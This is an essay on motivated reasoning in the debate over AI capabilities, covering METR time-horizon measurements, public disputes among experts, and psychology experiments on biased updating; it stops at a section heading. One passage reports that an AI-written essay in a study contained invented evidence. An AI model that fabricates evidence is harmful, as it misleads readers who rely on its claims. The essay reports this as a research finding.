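# Motivated Reasoning About AI Capabilities: Telling Real Disagreement Among Experts from Denial and Overconfidence

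## What is in dispute, and when is a view of it motivated?

Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to be true. The two sides in the argument over how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, and how much difference it will make, accuse each other of it. Some people who expect machines to take over AI research within a year or two think doubters cannot face what is coming. Some doubters think the believers have staked too much of their money or self-image on the belief.

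Views of AI's capabilities differ widely in late 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) that Elon Musk took this to mean that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered on 22 November, in remarks NDTV also reported, that we still lack fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. The same month the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) less than a year away,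 though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), which the French newspaper Libération published on 4 October. The writer Naam argued in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI at work is impressive but falls far short of the influential forecasts.

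### Four separate disagreements

Part of the dispute is about what AI systems can do now. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score the systems. Benchmarks can rank models but are much worse at showing how far apart they are. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, a small step in score could be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to fix this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Testers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and look for the length at which it succeeds half the time. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore means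 that the model fails about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours. The uncertainty is also large. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

People can disagree about what AI can do simply because they choose different success rates. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam used the same data but required 80% success, which reduced the task length to about 16 minutes, even after he corrected for faults that were not the models' own. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies a length 33 times longer. Both results describe the same agents, so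 people can quote whichever one supports the conclusion they want.

The kind of task also matters. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

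People also disagree about how fast AI is improving. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), gives the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon as about seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Mowshowitz reads this as confirming what the companies had been saying, though he reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. Naam objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

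People also disagree about AI's economic effects. Someone can accept every capability claimed above and still expect firms, regulators and professions to absorb it slowly. Williams, who calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism", accepts that progress is rapid but doubts that its effects will be as fast or as large as predicted. Whether economists who disagree about the economic gains also disagree about AI itself is a separate question.

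Finally, much of the dispute is about words. Musk and LeCun could agree on every fact about the proof and the cars and still disagree about whether a system that can do one but not the other counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but NDTV notes that there is no agreed threshold for it or for superintelligence, so a predicted date means little without the predictor's definition. Even the term "AI" is confusing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare using it to speaking a language whose only noun for transport is "vehicle", in which people would have to use the same word for bicycles and nuclear submarines.

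### Wanting to be accurate and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished the motive to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be, from the motive to reach a particular one. In the AI debate, "motivated reasoning" nearly always refers to reasoning driven by the second motive.

Wanting to be accurate usually improves people's judgement. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and anchored less on a starting number. In two of the studies, this expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the evidence. But in one experiment, people who expected to defend their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

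On Kunda's account, people who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but what they want biases their search for supporting material. A student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and then feels that the evidence supports her. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity" because the student doesn't notice that she could have used other things she knows to make the opposite case. If she can't find enough support, she has to give up the conclusion.

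That limit is weaker when the evidence is plentiful and mixed, as it is with AI. Whether people hope that AI is weak or strong, they can find real evidence for their view.

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that every supposed finding of motivated reasoning could also be explained by people reaching the flattering conclusion because it fitted what they already believed. Kunda takes this objection seriously. For example, an engineer who lived through the collapse of AI funding in the 1980s has reason to distrust the next boom, and his distrust may have nothing to do with what he wants to be true.

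Several other things look like motivated reasoning from outside. Honest error may be the most common. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how far AI would get at software engineering by the end of the year. By 5 March she was writing that the forecast felt "much too conservative", explaining that the trend she had extrapolated then seemed to speed up.

Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy justifies. A forecaster who says "90%" each time but is right six times in ten is overconfident, whether she is predicting breakthroughs or dead ends. She can be overconfident without wanting the outcomes she predicts. Testing for overconfidence requires many forecasts, because it involves checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

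Strategic statements are an awkward case because the speaker doesn't believe them. LeCun's remarks about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show how easily critics slide between accusing someone of delusion and accusing him of insincerity. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he called Amodei "deluded" on 1 October. In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would restrict freely available models and Anthropic would profit, as the Hindi daily Jagran reported in *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस*. A deluded man believes his warnings, whereas someone who exaggerates them for gain doesn't believe at least the exaggerated part. Evidence for one charge is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other, and outsiders seldom know enough to choose between them. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in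 a 2026 essay from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, guess that Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI mostly believe their own predictions.

The words "hype" and "denial" are loaded, so they need definitions too. Hype means claims about AI that are stronger than the evidence allows, whether the speaker believes them or makes them for effect. Many researchers think there is a lot of it. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a panel chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, draws on a survey in which 79% of those who answered disagreed that the public perception of AI matches the reality. But only about a third of the survey's respondents chose to address that topic, and they may well be the ones whom hype annoys. Denial is the motivated dismissal of evidence that AI is, or will become, more capable than one would like, so showing it requires showing both the evidence and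 the motive.

### Who wants what

Motives are easy to find on every side. People at AI companies own shares whose value depends on high expectations. Jordan, in his interview with Cerf, adds that talk of saving humanity gives a listed company a ready excuse when it misses a target. He is equally critical of young employees who resign with a warning, who he says get attention, feel virtuous and keep their stock options.

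Kumar and colleagues suspect the critics of motivated reasoning too. Writers, artists and academics could lose income and status if machines can do their work. They are often angry with the technology industry on moral grounds, and in some circles opposing AI has become a sign of belonging, so anyone who dissents can expect a pile-on. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Sceptics can also have a business interest, as LeCun does in his new AI company.

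The same motive can lead people to opposite views of AI. Fear may lead one person to dismiss it and another to see catastrophe in every new result. Moral opposition to the industry can just as easily lead people to call its products useless as to call them lethal. People may also be motivated to predict an outcome they don't want. Mowshowitz thinks that very fast progress would probably kill everyone. He can hardly want that, but anyone who has argued in public for years would like to have been right, including a professional sceptic with a following.

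### The charge of denialism

In late 2025 the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg, who heads an AI company, described talk of an AI bubble as a "societal defense mechanism", the first stage of grief at the prospect that humans will lose their cognitive supremacy. He was writing in VentureBeat, in *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk accuses journalists of similar denial and lists three forms of it: the claims that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" stringing words together by probability, and that its economic effects will be small.

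The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *The AI Con*, replied to another version of Rosenberg's essay with *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026). She says the label "denialism" serves to dismiss opponents as frightened, ill-informed or wishful, when they actually reject the premises that "AI" is one thing, that it is inevitable, and that it holds promise. The lawyer Richard Stevens made a related complaint in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He notes that denialism means rejecting established facts, whereas denial is a way of coping with unpleasant ones, and says Rosenberg slips from one to the other without naming anyone who does either.

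Rosenberg largely deserves the complaint. He cites surveys of business adoption, but he argues with unnamed "pundits" and gives no evidence about their state of mind. Mounk does better, since he answers each claim on its merits. He says, for instance, that if a chatbot does in moments what took skilled people weeks, the effect on the world is the same however it works inside. But his third form of denialism is doubt about a forecast, not denial of a fact, and he concedes that the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared when he wrote.

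Bender's reply has a gap as well. She says that fear and wishful thinking play no part among the critics, but on Kunda's account people aren't well placed to know that about themselves, let alone about their allies. She also declines an invitation to try the systems on the hardest cases, saying that testing products for companies isn't her job. That is a reasonable position on whom to work for, but it doesn't help settle what the systems can do. Sceptics can also use "hype" and "science fiction" in the same way that Rosenberg uses "denialism".

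Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could end the human species within years. Even if everything Jordan says about young people who resign is true of him, and he wanted attention and had already secured his shares, the warning could still be correct. His motives might explain why he spoke, but the evidence on whether AI will kill everyone is in what the systems can do and how well people can control them. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the scenario absurd but still objects to the attacks on Coxon's character. He distinguishes between what Coxon could have learned by working at two laboratories and what was speculation. Interests can be a reason to check a claim more carefully (how much more is a separate problem), but they don't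 replace checking it.

### How evidence should move a belief

Putting numbers on beliefs helps because readers can check the forecast and see when the forecaster changes it. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance that it would fall below 15 hours and the same chance that it would exceed 40.

A person's prior is the probability she gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. Williams thinks that the prior for an imminent superintelligence should be low, because its believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in history and "crazy things rarely happen". Somebody who starts from the trend lines instead will begin much higher. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, one writes the prior as odds and multiplies:

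odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

To use invented numbers, suppose a doubter gives a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) to the claim that AI systems will do most AI research unaided by the end of 2028, and a believer gives it 60% (6 to 4). METR then reports that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, and both judge that report three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The doubter moves to 3 to 9 (25%), and the believer moves to 18 to 4 (about 82%). Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, and the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57.

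Suppose the doubter thinks that higher spending would have produced nearly the same speed-up anyway, and sets the ratio at 1.2. His estimate barely moves, ending at about 12%. He may have read the work on spending soberly, or he may have chosen a low ratio because he dislikes the conclusion that a ratio of three would support. The believer can also go wrong in setting the ratio, by treating a company's praise of its own models as ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Nobody else can tell from the final percentages alone whether the reasoning was sober or motivated.

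## Can motive be seen in how someone responds to evidence?

Psychologists and political scientists have often tested for motivated reasoning, mostly in American voters, by showing people evidence they won't like and seeing whether they dismiss it. Critics have shown that nobody can infer much about motive from the results. In the debate over AI, the doubter in the last example barely changed his view when METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, and a believer might likewise dismiss a report that progress had stalled.

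### Why dismissing evidence proves little

An observer can't tell what motivates someone just from seeing him reject evidence. Suppose two people reject a scientific report on climate change and believe a newspaper article that calls warming a hoax. One wants to protect what he already thinks. The other is trying to get the right answer but has been misled, since he trusts the newspaper and has never trusted climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, raise this problem with most of the climate studies they review.

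In one of those studies, Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree about human-caused warming. Democrats became more convinced of it, as did Republicans who knew little about the subject, but well-informed Republicans didn't change their views. That looks like motivated reasoning, but it is also what would happen if well-informed Republicans had little trust in climate scientists. Even people who move in the opposite direction from the evidence may have good reason to. If I think a speaker knows a lot and has interests opposed to mine, it can be sensible to do the reverse of what he advises. Druckman and McGrath conclude that these studies can't identify motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

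The same problem arises with AI. Someone with no wishes about AI could share Naam's doubts about METR's findings at Anthropic. An engineer who watches AI agents finish real work every day may be right to discount a paper that calls such agents useless.

Asking people why they distrust a source doesn't reveal much more about their motives, because the distrust can itself come from what they want to be true. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives the example of a voter whose view of a favoured politician depends on how biased he thinks the newspapers are. Someone who wants AI to be weak could similarly come to believe, sincerely, that METR is unreliable.

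Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, disagrees with the critics and argues that motive is still the better explanation of what committed voters believe. In the United States, partisans' views on abortion predict their views on climate change and the minimum wage, although the three issues have no obvious logical connection. Williams concedes that this doesn't establish motive by itself, since members of a party also hear the same news and trust the same people. His theory is that loyalty makes people want to argue for their party, so they unconsciously become its press secretaries. He thinks this explains more of the findings than rival theories do. He may be right about voters in general, but we can't tell whether a particular person's doubts are motivated from an argument about which theory best fits a large body of research.

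### Every motivated reasoner has an honest double

The political scientist Andrew Little (2021) showed in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, in a natural model of motivated reasoning, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". This is an imaginary person who has no motive, updates by the odds rule given above, and holds the same beliefs as the motivated person whatever evidence arrives.

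In Little's model, a person would like some things to be true but also wants to be accurate. The penalty for inaccuracy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far his probabilities are from those the evidence supports. *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (Bronnikov, 2025), which builds on this model, gives the formula for the best compromise. The probability he gives each possible state of the world is its accurate probability multiplied by e^v, where v is how much he would like that state to be the real one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

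If there are only two possibilities, that a claim is true or that it is false, the rescaling cancels when we write the belief as odds:

motivated odds = accurate odds × m, where m = e^(v if true − v if false)

The multiplier m is below 1 for someone who would rather the claim were false, above 1 for someone who would rather it were true, and exactly 1 for someone who doesn't care. Now let evidence arrive:

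motivated odds afterwards = (odds before × likelihood ratio) × m

Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, this equals:

(odds before × m) × likelihood ratio

The second expression describes an honest person who started with different prior odds, namely the motivated person's accurate odds times m.

Suppose the claim is again that AI systems will do most AI research unaided by the end of 2028. Three people see a result with a likelihood ratio of 4, and later a second, independent result of the same strength. The first person has prior odds of 1 to 4 and no motive. The second would have the same odds, but he dislikes the claim enough to cut them to a quarter of that. The third has no motive and starts at 1 to 16.

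| | Before | After one result | After two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive, prior odds 1:4 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Motive cuts odds of 1:4 to a quarter | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| No motive, prior odds 1:16 | 6% | 20% | 50% |

The second and third people give the same answers at every stage. The motivated man also accepts each result at full strength and changes his estimate as much as he should, so an observer might well praise his open mind. The only effect of his wish is to keep him one result behind where he would otherwise be. The same is true of enthusiasts. Someone whose accurate odds are 1 to 4, but whose hopes multiply them by four, will reach 80% after one result, just as an honest person who began at 50% would.

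Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or politics respond to information has "no diagnostic value" for detecting motive, and that showing someone's responses fit Bayes' rule doesn't rule a motive out. A sceptic who defends his slow updating by pointing to a low prior is giving a consistent account, as is a believer who points to a high one, but either account could also be true of someone who believes what he wants.

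The equivalence assumes, among other things, that people have wishes about the world and not about their own beliefs. Bronnikov notes that without this assumption it is easy to find people who have no honest double, but he thinks it is reasonable, since a citizen might want to believe there is peace but would hardly take satisfaction in putting the probability of war at 0.87. Public debate about AI may produce some exceptions. A pundit who wants to look balanced could keep saying "50–50" while admitting that each new result is strong evidence. No honest person could do that, because anyone who thinks evidence is strong has to change their estimate.

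The multiplier also has to stay the same. If a researcher joins an AI company and his hopes change, his probabilities will shift without any new evidence. An outsider would still have trouble telling that his hopes caused the shift, because people who join AI companies usually learn something there.

Finally, the motive must not change how much weight the person gives the evidence. Suppose the man in the second row cuts every unwelcome result to a quarter of its strength. A result of strength 4 then has strength 1, and he never changes his view. He no longer resembles an honest person with a low prior, but one who thinks the source is worthless, which is the case Druckman and McGrath describe. A researcher cannot tell him apart from that honest person by observation alone.

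### Changing the motive and keeping the evidence

If experimenters assign motives at random, the groups will have the same priors and trust the same sources on average, so any difference between them must come from the motive. But it is hard to change what people want without also changing what they know.

A well-known study design by the legal scholar Dan Kahan comes close to showing motive. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes a study in which people read about a meteorology professor with excellent credentials and said whether he was an expert on global warming. Some read that he thought the risk was high, and others that he thought it was low. People were more likely to call him an expert when his position was the one that prevailed in their own cultural group. But changing the professor's position also changes how well it fits what the reader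 already believes, and it isn't unreasonable to think less of an expert who says something you have good grounds to think false.

Kahan answers that the motive shapes both a person's prior and the likelihood ratio he gives to new evidence, so he only appears to derive the second from the first. Experimenters could therefore keep the evidence the same and change what accepting it would mean for the person's group, for example by giving him information that makes climate science look more or less compatible with a belief in free markets. If only his prior matters, this change should not affect how he responds to the evidence. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, agrees that researchers need to manipulate motives directly but argues that this "has yet to be cleanly achieved".

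Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried another approach, varying when people acquired the motive. The order in which a Bayesian learns facts doesn't affect their final belief. But someone who learns which side they are on before reading the evidence can filter it as they read, which is hard to do if they learn their side afterwards.

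In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the experimenters could truthfully show some people two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposition, either before or after the endorsements. All the traditional signs of bias appeared. People rated reasons that agreed with their own view as better, and an endorsement from their own party instead of the other one raised their support by about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a favourable reason. But the endorsement had no more effect when people saw it before the reason. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the top of its 95% confidence interval was under one point. People may just have found the support of politicians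 they trust informative.

The second experiment left out the parties. The experimenters randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three propositions, with a possible bonus for being persuasive. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing, but only some knew as they read which side they would argue. People who argued in favour ended up more supportive than people who argued against, by about 7 points if they learned their side after reading and by nearly 12 points if they learned it before. The extra 4.7 points can't come from better information, since both groups read the same mix of information.

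How this happened is less certain. Little and Nunnari found no significant evidence that people remembered convenient facts better. An analysis they hadn't planned suggests that about half of the extra effect built up while people were reading, as those who knew their side gave more weight to information that would help their case.

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because they spend so much time arguing. If so, the people most at risk in the AI debate are those who argue about it in public, whether they predict a takeoff or a bust. This is a guess, since the research wasn't about AI and the participants came from an online panel. Still, it is striking that a randomly chosen side and a small bonus were enough to produce motivated reasoning.

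These experiments can't detect a motive that changes only a person's prior, because it produces no order effect. Little and Nunnari acknowledge this and call this form of motivated reasoning "nearly impossible to detect". They find it somewhat reassuring that this form does less harm in the long run, because enough shared evidence will eventually outweigh any difference in priors. In the table above, both people who start at 6% end up near certainty if results of the same strength keep coming. That is less reassuring if someone has to decide what to do about AI before then.

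### A message that should teach nothing

In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), the economist Michael Thaler tested for motive without first changing it. Participants answered factual questions with the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. Without being told which, participants had to say how likely the source was to be True News.

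Suppose someone gives 40 as her answer and the message says "higher". Her answer means she thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is above 40 and a 50% chance that it is below. True News would send this message if the truth were above 40, and Fake News would send it if the truth were below, so she should consider the message equally likely from either source. The likelihood ratio is 1, which means she has learned nothing about the source and should trust it exactly as much as if it had said "lower".

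The method works because Thaler fits the message to each person's own belief. Someone whose median is 10 and someone whose median is 90 should both find the message uninformative, so their different priors can't explain why they trust it. Their feelings about real newspapers don't matter either. If people trust "higher" more than "lower" when they would like the answer to be higher, honest updating can't explain the difference.

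About 1,000 Americans took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nine of the topics were political:

- crime under Obama
- upward mobility
- racial discrimination in the labour market
- whether boys or girls are better at maths
- refugees and violent crime
- the scientific consensus on climate change
- gun laws and homicide
- the politics of journalists
- whether Democrats or Republicans did better in the experiment

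Another question asked people how well they had done. On the political topics, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On three neutral topics, people's trust in messages was between the levels for these two kinds of political message. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people and got the same main results.

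The participants also put more trust in false messages that took them further from the truth than in true messages that would have corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected them to have a motive. This makes sense if their medians were already biased toward the answers they wanted, because messages pointing further in that direction would then tend to be false.

People might misreport their medians, but Thaler checked this and found that it didn't explain the results. They might also think that Fake News sends messages at random, but that belief leads to the same prediction. Little and Nunnari object, more seriously, that real news hardly ever consists of a statement that the truth is higher than you think. The design is very good at showing that motive can distort trust, but it can't show how much motive distorts how people read an actual report on AI.

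The test also can't show that someone's reasoning is free of motive. If a wish influenced a person's estimate only before the experiment, its effect is already in the median they report. They will sincerely think the truth is equally likely to be above or below that median, so they'll treat the two messages alike, as Little's honest double would. Thaler's 9 points must therefore come from wishes that affect how people judge new information, and a score of zero would not rule out a wish that had already shaped the estimate.

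### Are clever people more biased?

Expertise may not protect people from motivated reasoning. American surveys have repeatedly found that Democrats and Republicans disagree most about factual questions, such as the causes of climate change, when they are well educated or good with numbers. Kahan has argued that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side. This is consistent with Kunda's account, since clever people should be better at building a case for what they want to believe.

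In an experiment Kahan published in 2013, people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are often wrong. He told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that people who doubt it do. Participants on the left thought the test was more valid when told that believers score higher, and participants on the right thought so when told that doubters do. Those who scored highest were the most divided. Kahan, Ellen Peters and others later reported the same kind of result in an experiment on skill with numbers.

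Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that these designs still don't separate motive from prior belief. When Kahan switches which side the test makes look good, he also switches whether the claim fits what people already believe. Skilled reasoners may just be better at noticing when a claim conflicts with their beliefs.

Tappin and colleagues also point out that such studies measure what people say about the evidence, not what they end up believing. They describe an early experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They rated the research more harshly than other readers did but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Someone who complains at length about a METR study may have changed his mind because of it.

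In the first study of their own, Tappin and colleagues showed about 500 people 16 political statements, half of them favourable to each party, and asked how likely each was to be true. Participants then saw a signal that said TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. Each signal therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2, so the experimenters could calculate the correct new estimate for each person. Someone who gives a statement a 20% chance and sees TRUE should move to 33%. In a second study, the experimenters measured how informative people thought the signals were instead of specifying it. The experimenters found little evidence that more analytic people were more politically biased, and consistent evidence that they came closer to the correct answer.

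I put more weight on this result than on Kahan's as a test of updating, because the correct answer is known. But it covers much less of what experts do. A clever person can find almost nothing to dispute in a bare TRUE with a stated reliability, but can dispute the choice of tasks, the success rate and the funding in a report on AI capabilities. Skill could reduce bias in the first situation and increase it in the second. None of these experiments tested experts in their own field, so they don't support treating an AI researcher's expertise as protection against motivated reasoning or as a sign of it.

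### Running Thaler's test on AI forecasts

Experimenters could adapt Thaler's design to AI fairly easily. They would need questions whose answers they knew and the participants didn't, such as a question about a time horizon that METR had measured but not yet published. Questions about 2028 wouldn't work, because nobody knows the answers yet, so experimenters couldn't ensure that the messages from True News were true.

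Suppose a sceptic's median for the new model is 10 hours and an enthusiast's is 40. Each is told either that the real figure is higher than their median or that it is lower, and then says how likely the source is to be True News. If sceptics tended to trust "lower" and enthusiasts tended to trust "higher", their different expectations about AI couldn't explain that pattern. Asking them about something they have no stake in, such as attendance at a conference, would show whether people just prefer one of the two words.

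The hard part would be finding out what each person wants. Someone who fears AI might be relieved by a low figure, or might welcome a high one because it vindicates his warnings. Beforehand, the experimenters would have to record people's investments and public predictions and ask them which answer they would prefer.

Thaler, Little and Nunnari, and Tappin and colleagues did not ask about AI, though other researchers have used different methods to look for bias in judgements of AI. A trial with AI experts seems practical. If they answered as many questions as Thaler's participants and varied as much, 100 of them would give a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect an effect of 9 points. For a single person, the standard error would be about 19 points. The test could therefore show that sceptics or enthusiasts as a group trust what they want to hear, but not whether LeCun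 or Musk does.

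## What has been shown about bias in judging AI?

Several studies have compared people's judgements of AI with an outside measure, such as an expert's score or a record of how long the work took. They found that workers and doctors underrated AI, while programmers overrated it. It is harder to show that anyone made these errors because of what they wanted to be true.

### Workers who think machines can't do their job

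Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, asked a representative sample of German adults how much of their own occupation machines could do. On average, they guessed lower than the experts, and those in the most automatable occupations underestimated the most. After the researchers told a randomly chosen group the experts' figure, those people became more worried about their professional future and more willing to take further training. In highly automatable occupations, willingness to train rose by five percentage points.

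Ignorance could explain why the most exposed workers' guesses were the furthest off, although the pattern looks like denial because these workers had the most to lose. If everyone guessed 50%, someone whose occupation scores 100% would be 50 points too low, and someone whose occupation scores 20% would be 30 points too high, whatever either of them wanted. Ignorance of this kind doesn't explain why people guessed too low on average.

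The experts' figure comes from the Job-Futuromat, a tool run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute lists an occupation's core tasks and calculates the percentage that a computer or computer-controlled machine could do entirely by itself with current technology. Tax clerks score 100%, largely because ordinary accounting software could do their tasks before modern AI arrived, yet firms still employ them. A clerk who gives a low number may be thinking about whether her job will disappear rather than how many of its tasks a computer could do.

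Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, found the same error among employers. They surveyed German tax advisers about four occupations in their field, and the advisers underestimated how much of the work machines could do. When the researchers showed a random group the Job-Futuromat's estimates of that share, the advisers raised their own estimates, but less for advisers and auditors than for the clerks and assistants below them. The advisers may have been protecting their own profession, but they may also have had less to correct, because the Job-Futuromat's estimates were 62% for advisers and 57% for auditors, against 100% for clerks and 80% for assistants.

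Advisers who saw the scores also expected higher revenue and profits but hardly any extra wage growth, and they became more likely to see automation as an opportunity. Wishful thinking doesn't explain very well why they had underestimated something that they expected to make them money once they knew about it.

### Radiologists and lie detectors

Radiologists have a professional interest in AI being bad at reading scans. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for some cases and not for others. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although background information about the patient did, and the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them.

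Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose a radiologist starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a patient has pneumonia, then sees a shadow that is three times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. The AI also predicts pneumonia, and its prediction taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If she multiplies her starting odds by both ratios, she gets 12 to 4, or 75%. But if the AI reacted mostly to the same shadow, its prediction adds much less evidence. If it adds a ratio of only 1.5, the correct odds are 4.5 to 4, or about 53%.

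A radiologist who wanted AI to fail might make the first mistake, but so might one who was overconfident in her own judgment. The second mistake doesn't fit a wish for AI to fail, because it gives too much credit to an AI that agrees with the radiologist. The experiment varied the information radiologists had but not what they stood to lose, so it can't show whether the first mistake was motivated.

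People with no profession to protect also reject good advice from AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 members of the public judged whether written statements were true, with help from what they believed was an AI lie detector. Some used a version that was right 89% of the time and others used one that was right 54% of the time, and people followed the more accurate version more. But the more confident the AI's judgment was, the further they departed from it, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. These departures either made the results worse or made no difference.

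Participants neglected the AI's advice partly because they overrated their own ability to spot lies. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing others. These reasons have nothing to do with wanting AI to be weak. If ordinary people neglect AI's advice for these reasons, we can't assume that doctors do it to save their jobs.

### Two readings of the same text

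Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, studied whether people's beliefs about machine thinking affect how they perceive a text. They used two passages on the same subject, one by an AI model from the Chinese company Baidu and one by a student. The AI's passage had a clear structure but contained invented evidence, while the student's was livelier but strayed from its argument. The researchers did not tell the 129 students in the first part of the study who wrote which passage, but about nine in ten guessed correctly.

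People who preferred the student's passage called the AI's illogical but missed the weak reasoning in the student's. Those who preferred the AI's passage praised its evidence without noticing that the evidence was fake. In a second part with 204 usable responses, half rated the AI's passage lower than the student's, about a third rated it higher, and the rest rated the two equally. Cun and colleagues report that people's general opinion of AI's logic best predicted which passage they preferred.

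This is weak evidence even that people made errors. The participants were all students and judged only one pair of passages. The questions about AI in general seem to have come after the ratings, so reading a poor AI passage may have lowered people's opinion of AI rather than the other way round. The averages in the paper also contradict its text. They show a *lower* opinion of AI's logic among people who preferred the AI's passage, perhaps because of a labelling mistake. If the main finding holds up, it shows that people interpreted an ambiguous text according to what they already believed, which an honest person with a strong prior would also do.

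### Developers who thought they were faster

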